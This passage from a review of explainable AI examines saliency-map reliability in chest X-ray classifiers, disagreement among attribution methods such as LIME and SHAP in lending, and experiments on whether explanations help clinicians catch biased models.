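| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the markings on other X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The map in the second row marks where the disease usually is, without using the patient's X-ray. Only XRAI did significantly better. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing the randomisation test if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than its maps for two different patients. XRAI failed on both datasets, so the method whose maps best matched the disease was among those that depended least on what the network had learned. Guided BackProp, which had failed in 2018, passed on both.

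Two other older studies had mixed results. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking and found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM matched where radiologists looked about as well as the radiologists matched one another. The larger *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods on ten conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than radiologists. The study found the largest gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists for small abnormalities with complicated shapes.

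Saliency maps from newer models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area a radiologist had outlined. It did for 57.5 per cent of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer, a newer design. Radiologists asked to mark one point placed it inside the area for 88.8 per cent. The convolutional network's maps located 96.4 per cent of enlarged hearts on X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, but only 5.3 per cent of cases of pleural thickening at two hospitals in Vietnam. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that bigger models don't consistently produce better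 maps.

A poor match between a saliency map and a radiologist's outline doesn't prove that the map is wrong about the model. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, a faithful map will highlight the tag and score zero against the outline. These tests therefore measure the model and the map together. But the model can't fully account for the poor matches in Arun and colleagues' study, because the eight methods they tested explained the same network and got very different scores.

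Developers can also judge a map too generously. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* describes its Grad-CAM maps as "compelling evidence" that the model had learned real signs of disease. Yet the same paper gives the maps' average overlap with experts' outlines as 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much higher overlap of 0.72 on 912 lung scans.

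Another option is to build the map into the model, much as Rudin recommends. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies a chest X-ray patch by patch, so each patch's contribution is part of the calculation. Its AUC was 0.907 on ten conditions, against 0.908 for a comparable standard network, and 0.902 against 0.911 on all 14.

### Maps as a warning of individual mistakes

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether maps could warn of wrong diagnoses. For each finding a model flagged, they divided the share of the map's brightness that fell inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. A value of 1 means the brightness is spread evenly, and a higher value means it is concentrated on the chest.

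They then took pairs of one correct and one wrong flag and counted how often the correct one had the higher value. At the hospital that supplied the training data, it did in 48.4 per cent of pairs for the convolutional network and 52.4 per cent for the transformer, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Comparing flags by the model's own confidence, measured by how far its score was above the threshold for a flag, gave 64.6 and 66.0 per cent.

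In Vietnam, 56.6 per cent of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3 per cent. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the training hospital made the detector worse in Vietnam. Concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but with fewer in Vietnam.

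The convolutional network's maps had passed the randomisation test, and there is a sense in which they were exactly true. For this kind of network, the score $z_c$ for a finding $c$ is a constant plus the average of the map:

$$z_c=b_c+\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v).$$

$M_c(u,v)$ is the map's value at row $u$ and column $v$ of an $H \times W$ grid, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values. The map shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed over the grid. But a confident mistake also comes from strong evidence in the chest, so its map looks much like the map for a correct diagnosis.

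The measure is crude because it doesn't distinguish the right part of a lung from the wrong part, and the researchers didn't test whether radiologists would notice more. Still, a developer could have found the most serious fault in the study by simple counting. The convolutional network detected under 1 per cent of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford Hospital, compared with 42 per cent at the training hospital. It still ranked the patients fairly well, so the main problem was a threshold that didn't suit the new hospital.

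### Faults the developer doesn't suspect

When a saliency map highlights the corner of a horse photograph, anyone can see the tag there. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the developer doesn't know what to look for. They planted false cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. In others, the cue was stripes or a blurred background.

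To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had put in another class. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class associated with the cue. They also trained normal models, in which fewer than 10 per cent of the images switched.

When the image contained the tag, the maps of the faulty models highlighted it, but so did the maps of the normal models. The next table gives the SSIM between the plain gradient map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

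| Images with the tag added | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For the dog images, the maps from the model that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal map for a model that relied on it than the maps from the model that actually did. A developer who saw a bright tag on a map could easily have blamed a faultless model. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background.

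Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on images without the tag, which a developer who didn't suspect the tag might happen to look at. They concluded that the maps would not alert her. Their figures are less clear-cut. For most methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a developer normally has only one model, and a slightly unusual map of a hand with no tag in it gives her little reason to think of tags.

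The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among those who weren't told about possible false cues, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with saliency maps. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were told, the median with maps was also 3.

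Only people who were told about the cues and used a method called TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV uses a network's internal activations to measure how much the output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". It produced fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur and could detect only concepts that someone had thought to test. TCAV is one method from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about newer ways of examining a network's internals.

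*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a procedure that finds and describes sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations, so nobody has to name the cue in advance. It identified three of the four planted cues that classifiers had learned to rely on. For the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. Because the researchers planted these faults themselves, the results don't show how often the procedure would find one in a classifier already in use.

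Once a developer suspects that a model relies on a tag, she can test this without a map. Adebayo and colleagues did so by adding a tag to other images and counting how many predictions changed. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed a tag instead, and their classifier failed the test. Both tests check the model's predictions directly, so their results don't depend on whether a map is faithful. A map is useful earlier, before the developer has thought of the tag.

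## When explanation methods disagree: what a regulator can rely on

Saliency methods can produce very different maps of the same network, and methods for tabular data can differ just as much. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues trained a model on a standard income dataset and used four methods to explain its prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large value to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method that uses counterfactuals gave its largest value to the ninth. If a lender had used this model to refuse a loan, a regulator checking the refusal letter would want to know which of these inputs was the main reason.

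### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By this they meant that the explanations differed in which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or whether an input counted for or against the outcome. They didn't count differences in the numbers alone, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

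Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top inputs in two explanations, as in this invented example. A minus sign means the input counted against the applicant.

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (−) | Debt (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Savings (−) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Age (−) |
| 4 | Savings (−) | Time in job (−) |

The lists share three inputs out of four, so their feature agreement is 0.75. Debt and age have the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.5. Debt and savings have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only debt matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare the order of a whole set of inputs that the user chooses.

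The researchers applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model) and four methods that use gradients. For a neural network trained to predict COMPAS scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings closer to opposite than alike for several defendants. The methods agreed more on which five inputs mattered most, but this means little because any two sets of five out of seven inputs share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95 per cent of the top regions, but two gradient methods gave almost unrelated rankings of individual pixels.

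To find out how people settle such disagreements, the researchers showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people, about half of them academics. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time. They chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of the input, in 7.0 per cent of its disagreements with other methods. The most common reasons they gave were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, that its explanation matched their intuition, and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

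Fourteen of the participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement, and five had no way to settle the disagreement. These 12 people make up the paper's figure of 86 per cent for practitioners who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. Still, only the other two, who suggested a measure such as fidelity, proposed to check the explanation against the model. Someone going by intuition could have rejected the cheek detector's heat map because it looked wrong, and so missed the fault in the detector.

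### A test with a known answer

Researchers can judge explanation methods directly by testing them on a model whose true input importances they know. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, did this with a model that detects past heart attacks from people's answers to an American health survey. The model adds up contributions from single inputs and from some pairs of inputs. Every contribution is visible, so the researchers could calculate exactly how important each input was overall.

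They then ran KernelSHAP and LIME on this model and used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings with the true one. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of inputs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Method | Samples | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
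| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | Any number tried | about 0.63 | 81% |

A sample here appears to be one respondent's explanation, which the researchers averaged with others to rank the inputs overall. KernelSHAP's ranking improved with more samples, but LIME's eventually stopped improving. The overlap between LIME's top ten and the true top ten was 0.45, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number of distinct inputs across the two. LIME therefore identified about six of the ten correctly, slightly better than the paper's statement that it misidentified roughly half.

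The test concerns importance across the whole survey, so it doesn't show how accurate either method is for one person. LIME may also have scored low partly because its coefficients estimate how the output changes near each case, not how much an input contributes across everyone. Two methods can therefore disagree either because one estimates badly or because they measure different things.

### Why methods disagree

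Explanation methods often disagree because they use different baselines. The choice of baseline also changed the first reason given in the scorecard letters. Suppose a lender's risk score adds 2 points for every £1,000 an applicant wants to borrow and 5 points for every missed payment. Someone who asks for £20,000 and has missed four payments scores 60, and the lender refuses the loan.

| Baseline | Loan size | Missed payments | Total |
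|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both inputs | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Average applicant (£18,000, one missed payment) | 4 | 15 | 19 |

Both rows contain exact Shapley values for the same person and the same model. The main reason for the refusal is the size of the loan when the baseline is zero, but the missed payments when the baseline is the average applicant. The average applicant is the more sensible baseline here, because nobody applies for a loan of zero.

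An input also gets an attribution of zero if the applicant has the same value for it as everyone in the reference group, however much the model relies on that input. In a toy example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues compared one person first with her own group and then with everyone. Changing the reference group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

The same arithmetic explains a pattern in the results of Krishna and colleagues. On tabular data, Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. But methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other. The plain gradient of the lender's risk score is 2 for loan size and 5 for missed payments, and the first figure would change if the lender measured loans in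 hundreds of pounds. Gradient × Input gives 40 and 20, exactly as Integrated Gradients does with a baseline of zero. Much of the disagreement in the study probably arose because the two pairs were correctly measuring different things.

Explanation methods can also disagree when inputs are correlated. Suppose a lender's model receives an applicant's income and district but ignores the district, so that her score is her income in thousands. Her score is 30 and the average is 40. Everyone in a district earns the same, so her district reveals her income. If the explanation software treats the inputs as independent, it assigns −10 to income and 0 to district. If it accounts for the correlation, whichever input it considers first explains the whole difference, and averaging over both orders gives each input −5. The first result shows which input the model uses, while the second shows how much each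 input reveals about her score and could easily lead a regulator to wrongly accuse the lender of basing the score on her district.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, a lender's model might use monthly pay and annual income, which are nearly interchangeable. Retraining could produce an equally accurate model that relies on annual income instead of monthly pay. A ranking that describes both models correctly would have to change between them, so it would not be stable. The remaining option is to give up completeness and leave the two inputs unranked, which in a refusal letter might mean writing only "income".

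Selbæk and Hammer found that correlation between inputs also affects which method works best. On real datasets with correlated inputs, SHAP reconstructed a model's predictions best. When the inputs were independent, it did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction at each value of an input.

Random sampling also makes explanations differ. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that runs approximate SHAP twice with different random seeds and gets two different sets of important inputs. Using more samples usually fixes this. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and they calculated the Shapley values exactly for the COMPAS data, so sampling can't explain most of the disagreement they found.

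*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree because they share an unsuitable baseline. Scores for the quality of explanations can also be unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations to see which scores would fall, but the damaged explanations scored higher than the intact ones on two common measures, complexity and sparseness.

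### What an attribution can't tell an applicant

Even an exact attribution may not show whether a change would help an applicant. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. An applicant earning £30,000 scores 0.5, while everyone in the reference group earns £60,000 and scores 0.8. Because income is the only input, its Shapley value is the whole difference, −0.3. That value is the same whether scores rise steadily with income, so that an extra £1,000 would help her, or dip just above £30,000 before rising to 0.8, so that the same raise would hurt her.

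*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for methods with two properties, which both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. The first is local accuracy, which means that the values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The second is that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

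The theorem also requires that the baseline include cases some distance from the applicant, and that the family of possible models be flexible enough to behave in a given way near her and take many different shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a score that falls as an input increases and a score that rises. Sensitivity is the chance that she detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that she correctly rules it out when the first is present. If she wants a rule that works for every model in the family, then

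$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip does equally well, with 0.5 for both. The proof generalises the income example by taking two models that behave differently near the applicant and adjusting them far from the applicant until their attributions match.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on any particular lender's model. Strictly stated, it also excludes ensembles of decision trees, because it requires models that can follow sloping lines, and a tree's output changes in steps. But the two income models could also rise and fall in steps, as a tree's output does.

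Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the problem occurs in practice. They trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could show which way to change an input, or whether changing it mattered much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some tabular datasets. LIME can therefore be the better guide to small changes, even though it was worse than KernelSHAP at recovering overall importances.

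Bilodeau and colleagues also describe what remains possible. If the model is linear, attributions reveal its behaviour correctly. For extremely small changes, the gradient is enough. For anything else, one can change the input and run the model again. To find out whether varying an input over a range $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, an examiner can try $n$ random values in that range. If the output never changes faster than $L$ times the input, then the chance of detecting an effect is at least

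$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and there are no false alarms. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. The cost rises steeply when several inputs might matter together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it would take roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90 per cent.

### When the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests

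An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation and can try several methods. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. When a bank refuses a loan, the context is adversarial, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank. The bank therefore has little incentive to send her the most revealing explanation, and it can choose from many others.

The organisation explaining its decision can choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and the model. On a standard credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) gave the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when both made the same prediction for a patient.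 Researchers have also shown that explanations can be made deliberately misleading.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output, so an outsider can't show that a bank picked the wrong one. They conclude that after-the-fact explanations can't serve the law's purposes when interests conflict.

The argument is convincing for rankings of inputs, but some other explanations can be checked. A counterfactual is either true or false of the model. All 100 counterfactuals for an applicant can be true, though, and the bank can choose which to send. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that writes to tell a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for less money. Everything in the letter is true, but it doesn't tell her that the bank would have approved her if she had been a man, which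 is the fact she most needs to contest the decision.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner can check an explanation against the model only by running the model. An examiner who can do that may as well test the model directly and ignore the explanation. This is good advice for a regulator. But an applicant can't run the model, and a stated reason may be her only clue that her file contains a mistake.

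### Declaring the method in advance

If a lender had to declare its method, settings and baseline before it saw any applications, and then use them for everyone, it would have much less freedom to choose which reasons to give. It could no longer blame the size of the loan in one letter and missed payments in the next just because those reasons were convenient. If it also recorded the random seed, an examiner could recompute any explanation and get the same result. Accountants accept a similar arrangement for inventory, which a company can value in several reasonable ways as long as it applies its chosen method consistently.

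Bordt and colleagues accept parts of this defence. Researchers have found principled ways to choose some settings, such as how far from the case LIME looks. An examiner with the source code could confirm that the lender had implemented its method properly. But they point out that the explanations would still depend on the exact model, which the lender chooses. The lender's choice is probably narrower in practice, because it needs a model that predicts well. Still, many different models may predict about equally well.

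A lender could declare a baseline that suited it and then apply it consistently, so the defence is stronger if the regulator sets the baseline or has to approve it. Even then, consistency doesn't make an explanation informative. A declared baseline would have given −0.3 for both income models, and the applicant still wouldn't have known whether a raise would help.

### What financial supervisors ask for

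Supervisors want banks to be able to explain their models, but they are still working out how to apply existing rules to AI. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. The views are their own, and the paper doesn't bind banks. They write in the abstract that explainability is essential for accountability, compliance and consumer trust, and that deep learning and language models are often difficult to explain.

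CMS's *BIS* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the BIS paper discusses the difficulty of applying current guidance on model risk management to AI models and suggests ways to deal with it. Model risk management is the set of procedures a bank uses to test and control its models. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* adds that regulators worry most about activities that involve clients and about core functions such as underwriting, and that they may need to find a compromise between performance and explainability. Gilliéron's *Explainability of an AI system* (2025) reports that the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, made explainability a key point for banks in its December 2024 guidance on AI.

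A general requirement for explainability doesn't determine which explanation counts when LIME and SHAP give different reasons for a decision. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by also using other evidence.

| Evidence | What a regulator can learn from it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one decision | The reasons the lender gives for it | Other true reasons that a different method or baseline would reveal |
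| Outcome tests | Whether approvals or errors differ between groups | Why they differ, and whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Documentation | Which inputs the model uses, where they come from and how the lender tested it | Whether the documents match the model in use |
| Access to the model | How it treats cases that the regulator chooses | Problems the regulator doesn't think to test for |

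The heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues shows that outcome tests can reveal a problem without anyone having to read the model. At one threshold, the readable model detected 89.0 per cent of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4 per cent of women's. A model made of boosted decision trees had almost the same average gap. When the researchers removed every term involving sex from the readable model, the average gap fell from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3 but didn't disappear, because other inputs carry information about sex. A regulator who saw that sex had an attribution of zero could therefore have wrongly concluded that the model worked equally well for women.

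Documentation would have revealed a different fault. The full set of 39 inputs included an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and whether the person had had a chest scan. People often have such a diagnosis or scan because doctors have already found heart trouble, so a model that relies on them isn't doing much screening. Removing these two inputs lowered the AUC of all ten models in the study from about 0.89 to about 0.84. Someone who knew how doctors diagnose heart disease could have spotted the problem from the list of inputs. But an attribution that ranked angina first might have looked reassuring, because that ranking makes medical sense.

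Bordt and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. An examiner who can only submit cases and see the outputs can compare the outputs for different groups, using data the lender didn't choose. An examiner who also has the source code and training data can retrain the model with different settings and see what changes. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how much an examiner can establish by submitting cases, and that regulators may lack the resources for the more powerful tests.

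A regulator with either level of access can also check refusal letters. It can take a sample of applicants, improve the input that each letter named and run the model again. It should test combinations of inputs too, since some rules, like rule A in the first section, require more than one change.

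## Doctors and court users: what explanations do to human judgement

A doctor treating a patient usually can't test a model on cases of her own choosing, as a regulator can, so she has to spot its errors from its output and any explanation that comes with it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested whether clinicians can do this in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

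Researchers surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each participant reviewed real patients' histories, chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether the patients' acute respiratory failure was due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that participants assessed two patients without help, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

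Three of the six predictions came from deliberately biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Accuracy |
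|---|---|---|
| No model | | 73% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | about 64% |

The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and this improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

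Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, because the researchers had made the maps obvious. These maps did show the fault, so whether saliency maps are faithful is a separate problem. But a clinician who sees bright patches over the bones still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age and therefore overestimates pneumonia in old people. She then has to set the prediction aside and make the diagnosis herself.

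The experiment is several years old and tested X-ray classifiers rather than language models that generate written arguments for a diagnosis. The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey instead of treating patients. They also saw only six predictions, so they had little chance to learn from experience when a model was unreliable.

### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means following a system's wrong advice. The simplest way to measure it is by the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. For a stricter test, researchers also record people's answers before showing them the advice, because someone who would have made the same mistake alone has not been misled.

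Accuracy alone can hide overreliance. For yes-or-no questions, let $a$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $r$ the share of right recommendations people accept and $w$ the share of wrong ones they accept. Their accuracy is then

$$a\,r+(1-a)(1-w).$$

Suppose a system is right 80 per cent of the time, and people accept 90 per cent of its right recommendations and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Their own decisions are then right 80 per cent of the time. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by five percentage points, their accuracy rises to 83 per cent, although they have become no better at telling good advice from bad. If the system were right only 40 per cent of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 60 to 59 per cent.

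An experiment that uses only correct advice can't show whether an explanation helps people judge the advice or merely persuades them to follow it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but acknowledges that every recommendation in the experiment was correct, so agreeing more often could only help.

### Readable models and team accuracy

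*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether a model's mistakes are easier to spot when the model is readable. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others got the same predictions from a black box.

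People who saw the readable model with two inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see how it worked were less able to correct it, apparently because they had too much information. This is evidence against expecting users to catch a model's mistakes just because they can read it, but it is a weaker objection to Rudin's case for readable models, which also relies on letting courts and defendants inspect a rule and object to it.

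Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help a person and a system do better together than either does alone. They used three datasets on which the system was about as accurate as people. This is a fairer test of teamwork, since a much weaker partner may have little to add. The system's recommendations improved people's accuracy, but explanations did not improve it further. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

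Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which combines the results of many experiments. They found that people with an AI system and its explanations outperformed people working alone, but found no difference between people who had the explanations and people who had only the predictions. The first comparison shows that the advice was useful, but researchers who make only that comparison can easily attribute to the explanation a benefit that came from the prediction.

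Medical studies can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction by showing the prediction first. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the system's prediction and 88.5 per cent when a saliency map was added. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked through these conditions in order, so even that small gain could have come from looking at the scans again.

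The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous study randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual explanations, LIME or a third method. Counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

### When checking is easy

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they expect to gain, rather than simply trusting machines too much. Overreliance may therefore be avoidable. In the paper's five experiments, with 731 participants in all, a simulated AI system named an exit from a maze, and the participant had to decide whether it was the right one.

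Solving a hard maze takes time, but anyone can quickly see that a proposed path runs through a wall. The researchers therefore varied how easily people could check the system's path. Some participants saw only the exit it had chosen. Others got written directions such as "left, left, up" or saw the path drawn on the maze. In two further versions, the drawn path either stopped or changed colour where it hit a wall.

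Overreliance depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were, and on how much money people could earn for a correct answer. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. This probably accounts for some of the disappointing results in other studies, including those with heat maps. A doctor can't confirm a diagnosis of pneumonia just by seeing which part of the lung a heat map highlights. She still has to read the X-ray, which is most of the work the system was meant to save her.

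Written explanations can help when people have something to check them against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared written explanations of a system's verdict, written explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation in an experiment with about 200 people. The researchers expected explanations of uncertainty to be better at helping people decide whether to agree with the system, but the two kinds did not differ in the ways they had predicted. Participants reported using the explanations in 55.5 per cent of cases when the system was right and 48.1 per cent when it was wrong. Some said they had found errors by comparing an explanation with the evidence. The gap of about seven points suggests that people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, though the figures are self-reported.

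Another way to make checking easier is to shorten the explanation, as Miller's work on selecting causes suggests. *Selective Explanations* (2023) used people's input to choose which words in a text to highlight. In two studies, participants felt they understood the AI system better. Results for reducing overreliance were promising on a random sample of cases, but showed no significant improvement on a fixed set. People's sense of how well they understand a system is therefore a poor guide to whether they will catch its mistakes.

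A simple warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased system. Participants adopted less of the system's bias when they were warned about its errors. Such a warning gives people a reason to check the system's predictions, though it doesn't explain any particular one. The diseases were also invented, so participants had no medical knowledge to draw on, and the effect on doctors could differ.

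### Validation in place of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that existing explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors trustworthy reasons for decisions about individual patients, and that medicine should rely on testing instead. Like Rudin, they object that a heat map doesn't show how the model uses the bright area. A doctor who sees a sign of pneumonia there will naturally assume that the model used that sign.

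They therefore recommend thorough validation, both on held-back patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and on patients from elsewhere. They also warn against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they work. Based on her own experiment, Jabbour similarly recommends careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them. In the study of chest X-rays at new hospitals described earlier, counting missed diagnoses revealed a serious fault that the maps did not.

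But validation can miss a fault that is present in all the records. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death could have passed a test on other patients from the same hospitals, because doctors there had treated those asthmatic patients aggressively too. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* uses this case to show that a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the patient's risk *before* any treatment. If she learns that asthma lowered the estimate, she has a specific reason to override it for this patient, which an overall accuracy figure would not give her.

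*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives another example, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The model could be accurate while priests kept visiting the same kinds of patients, but might go wrong if that changed. Someone who saw the list of important inputs could spot the problem before any new hospital had data to test.

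Both examples involve a named fact that a doctor can check against what she knows. "Asthma lowered the estimated risk" contradicts her training, which is enough to make her suspicious. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians had to infer from a picture of bones that the model was using age. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against heat maps but weaker against a faithful statement that names the decisive inputs. A hospital should still validate the model first, because busy doctors will miss some faults and no explanation makes an inaccurate model safe.

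### Judges and hypothetical defendants

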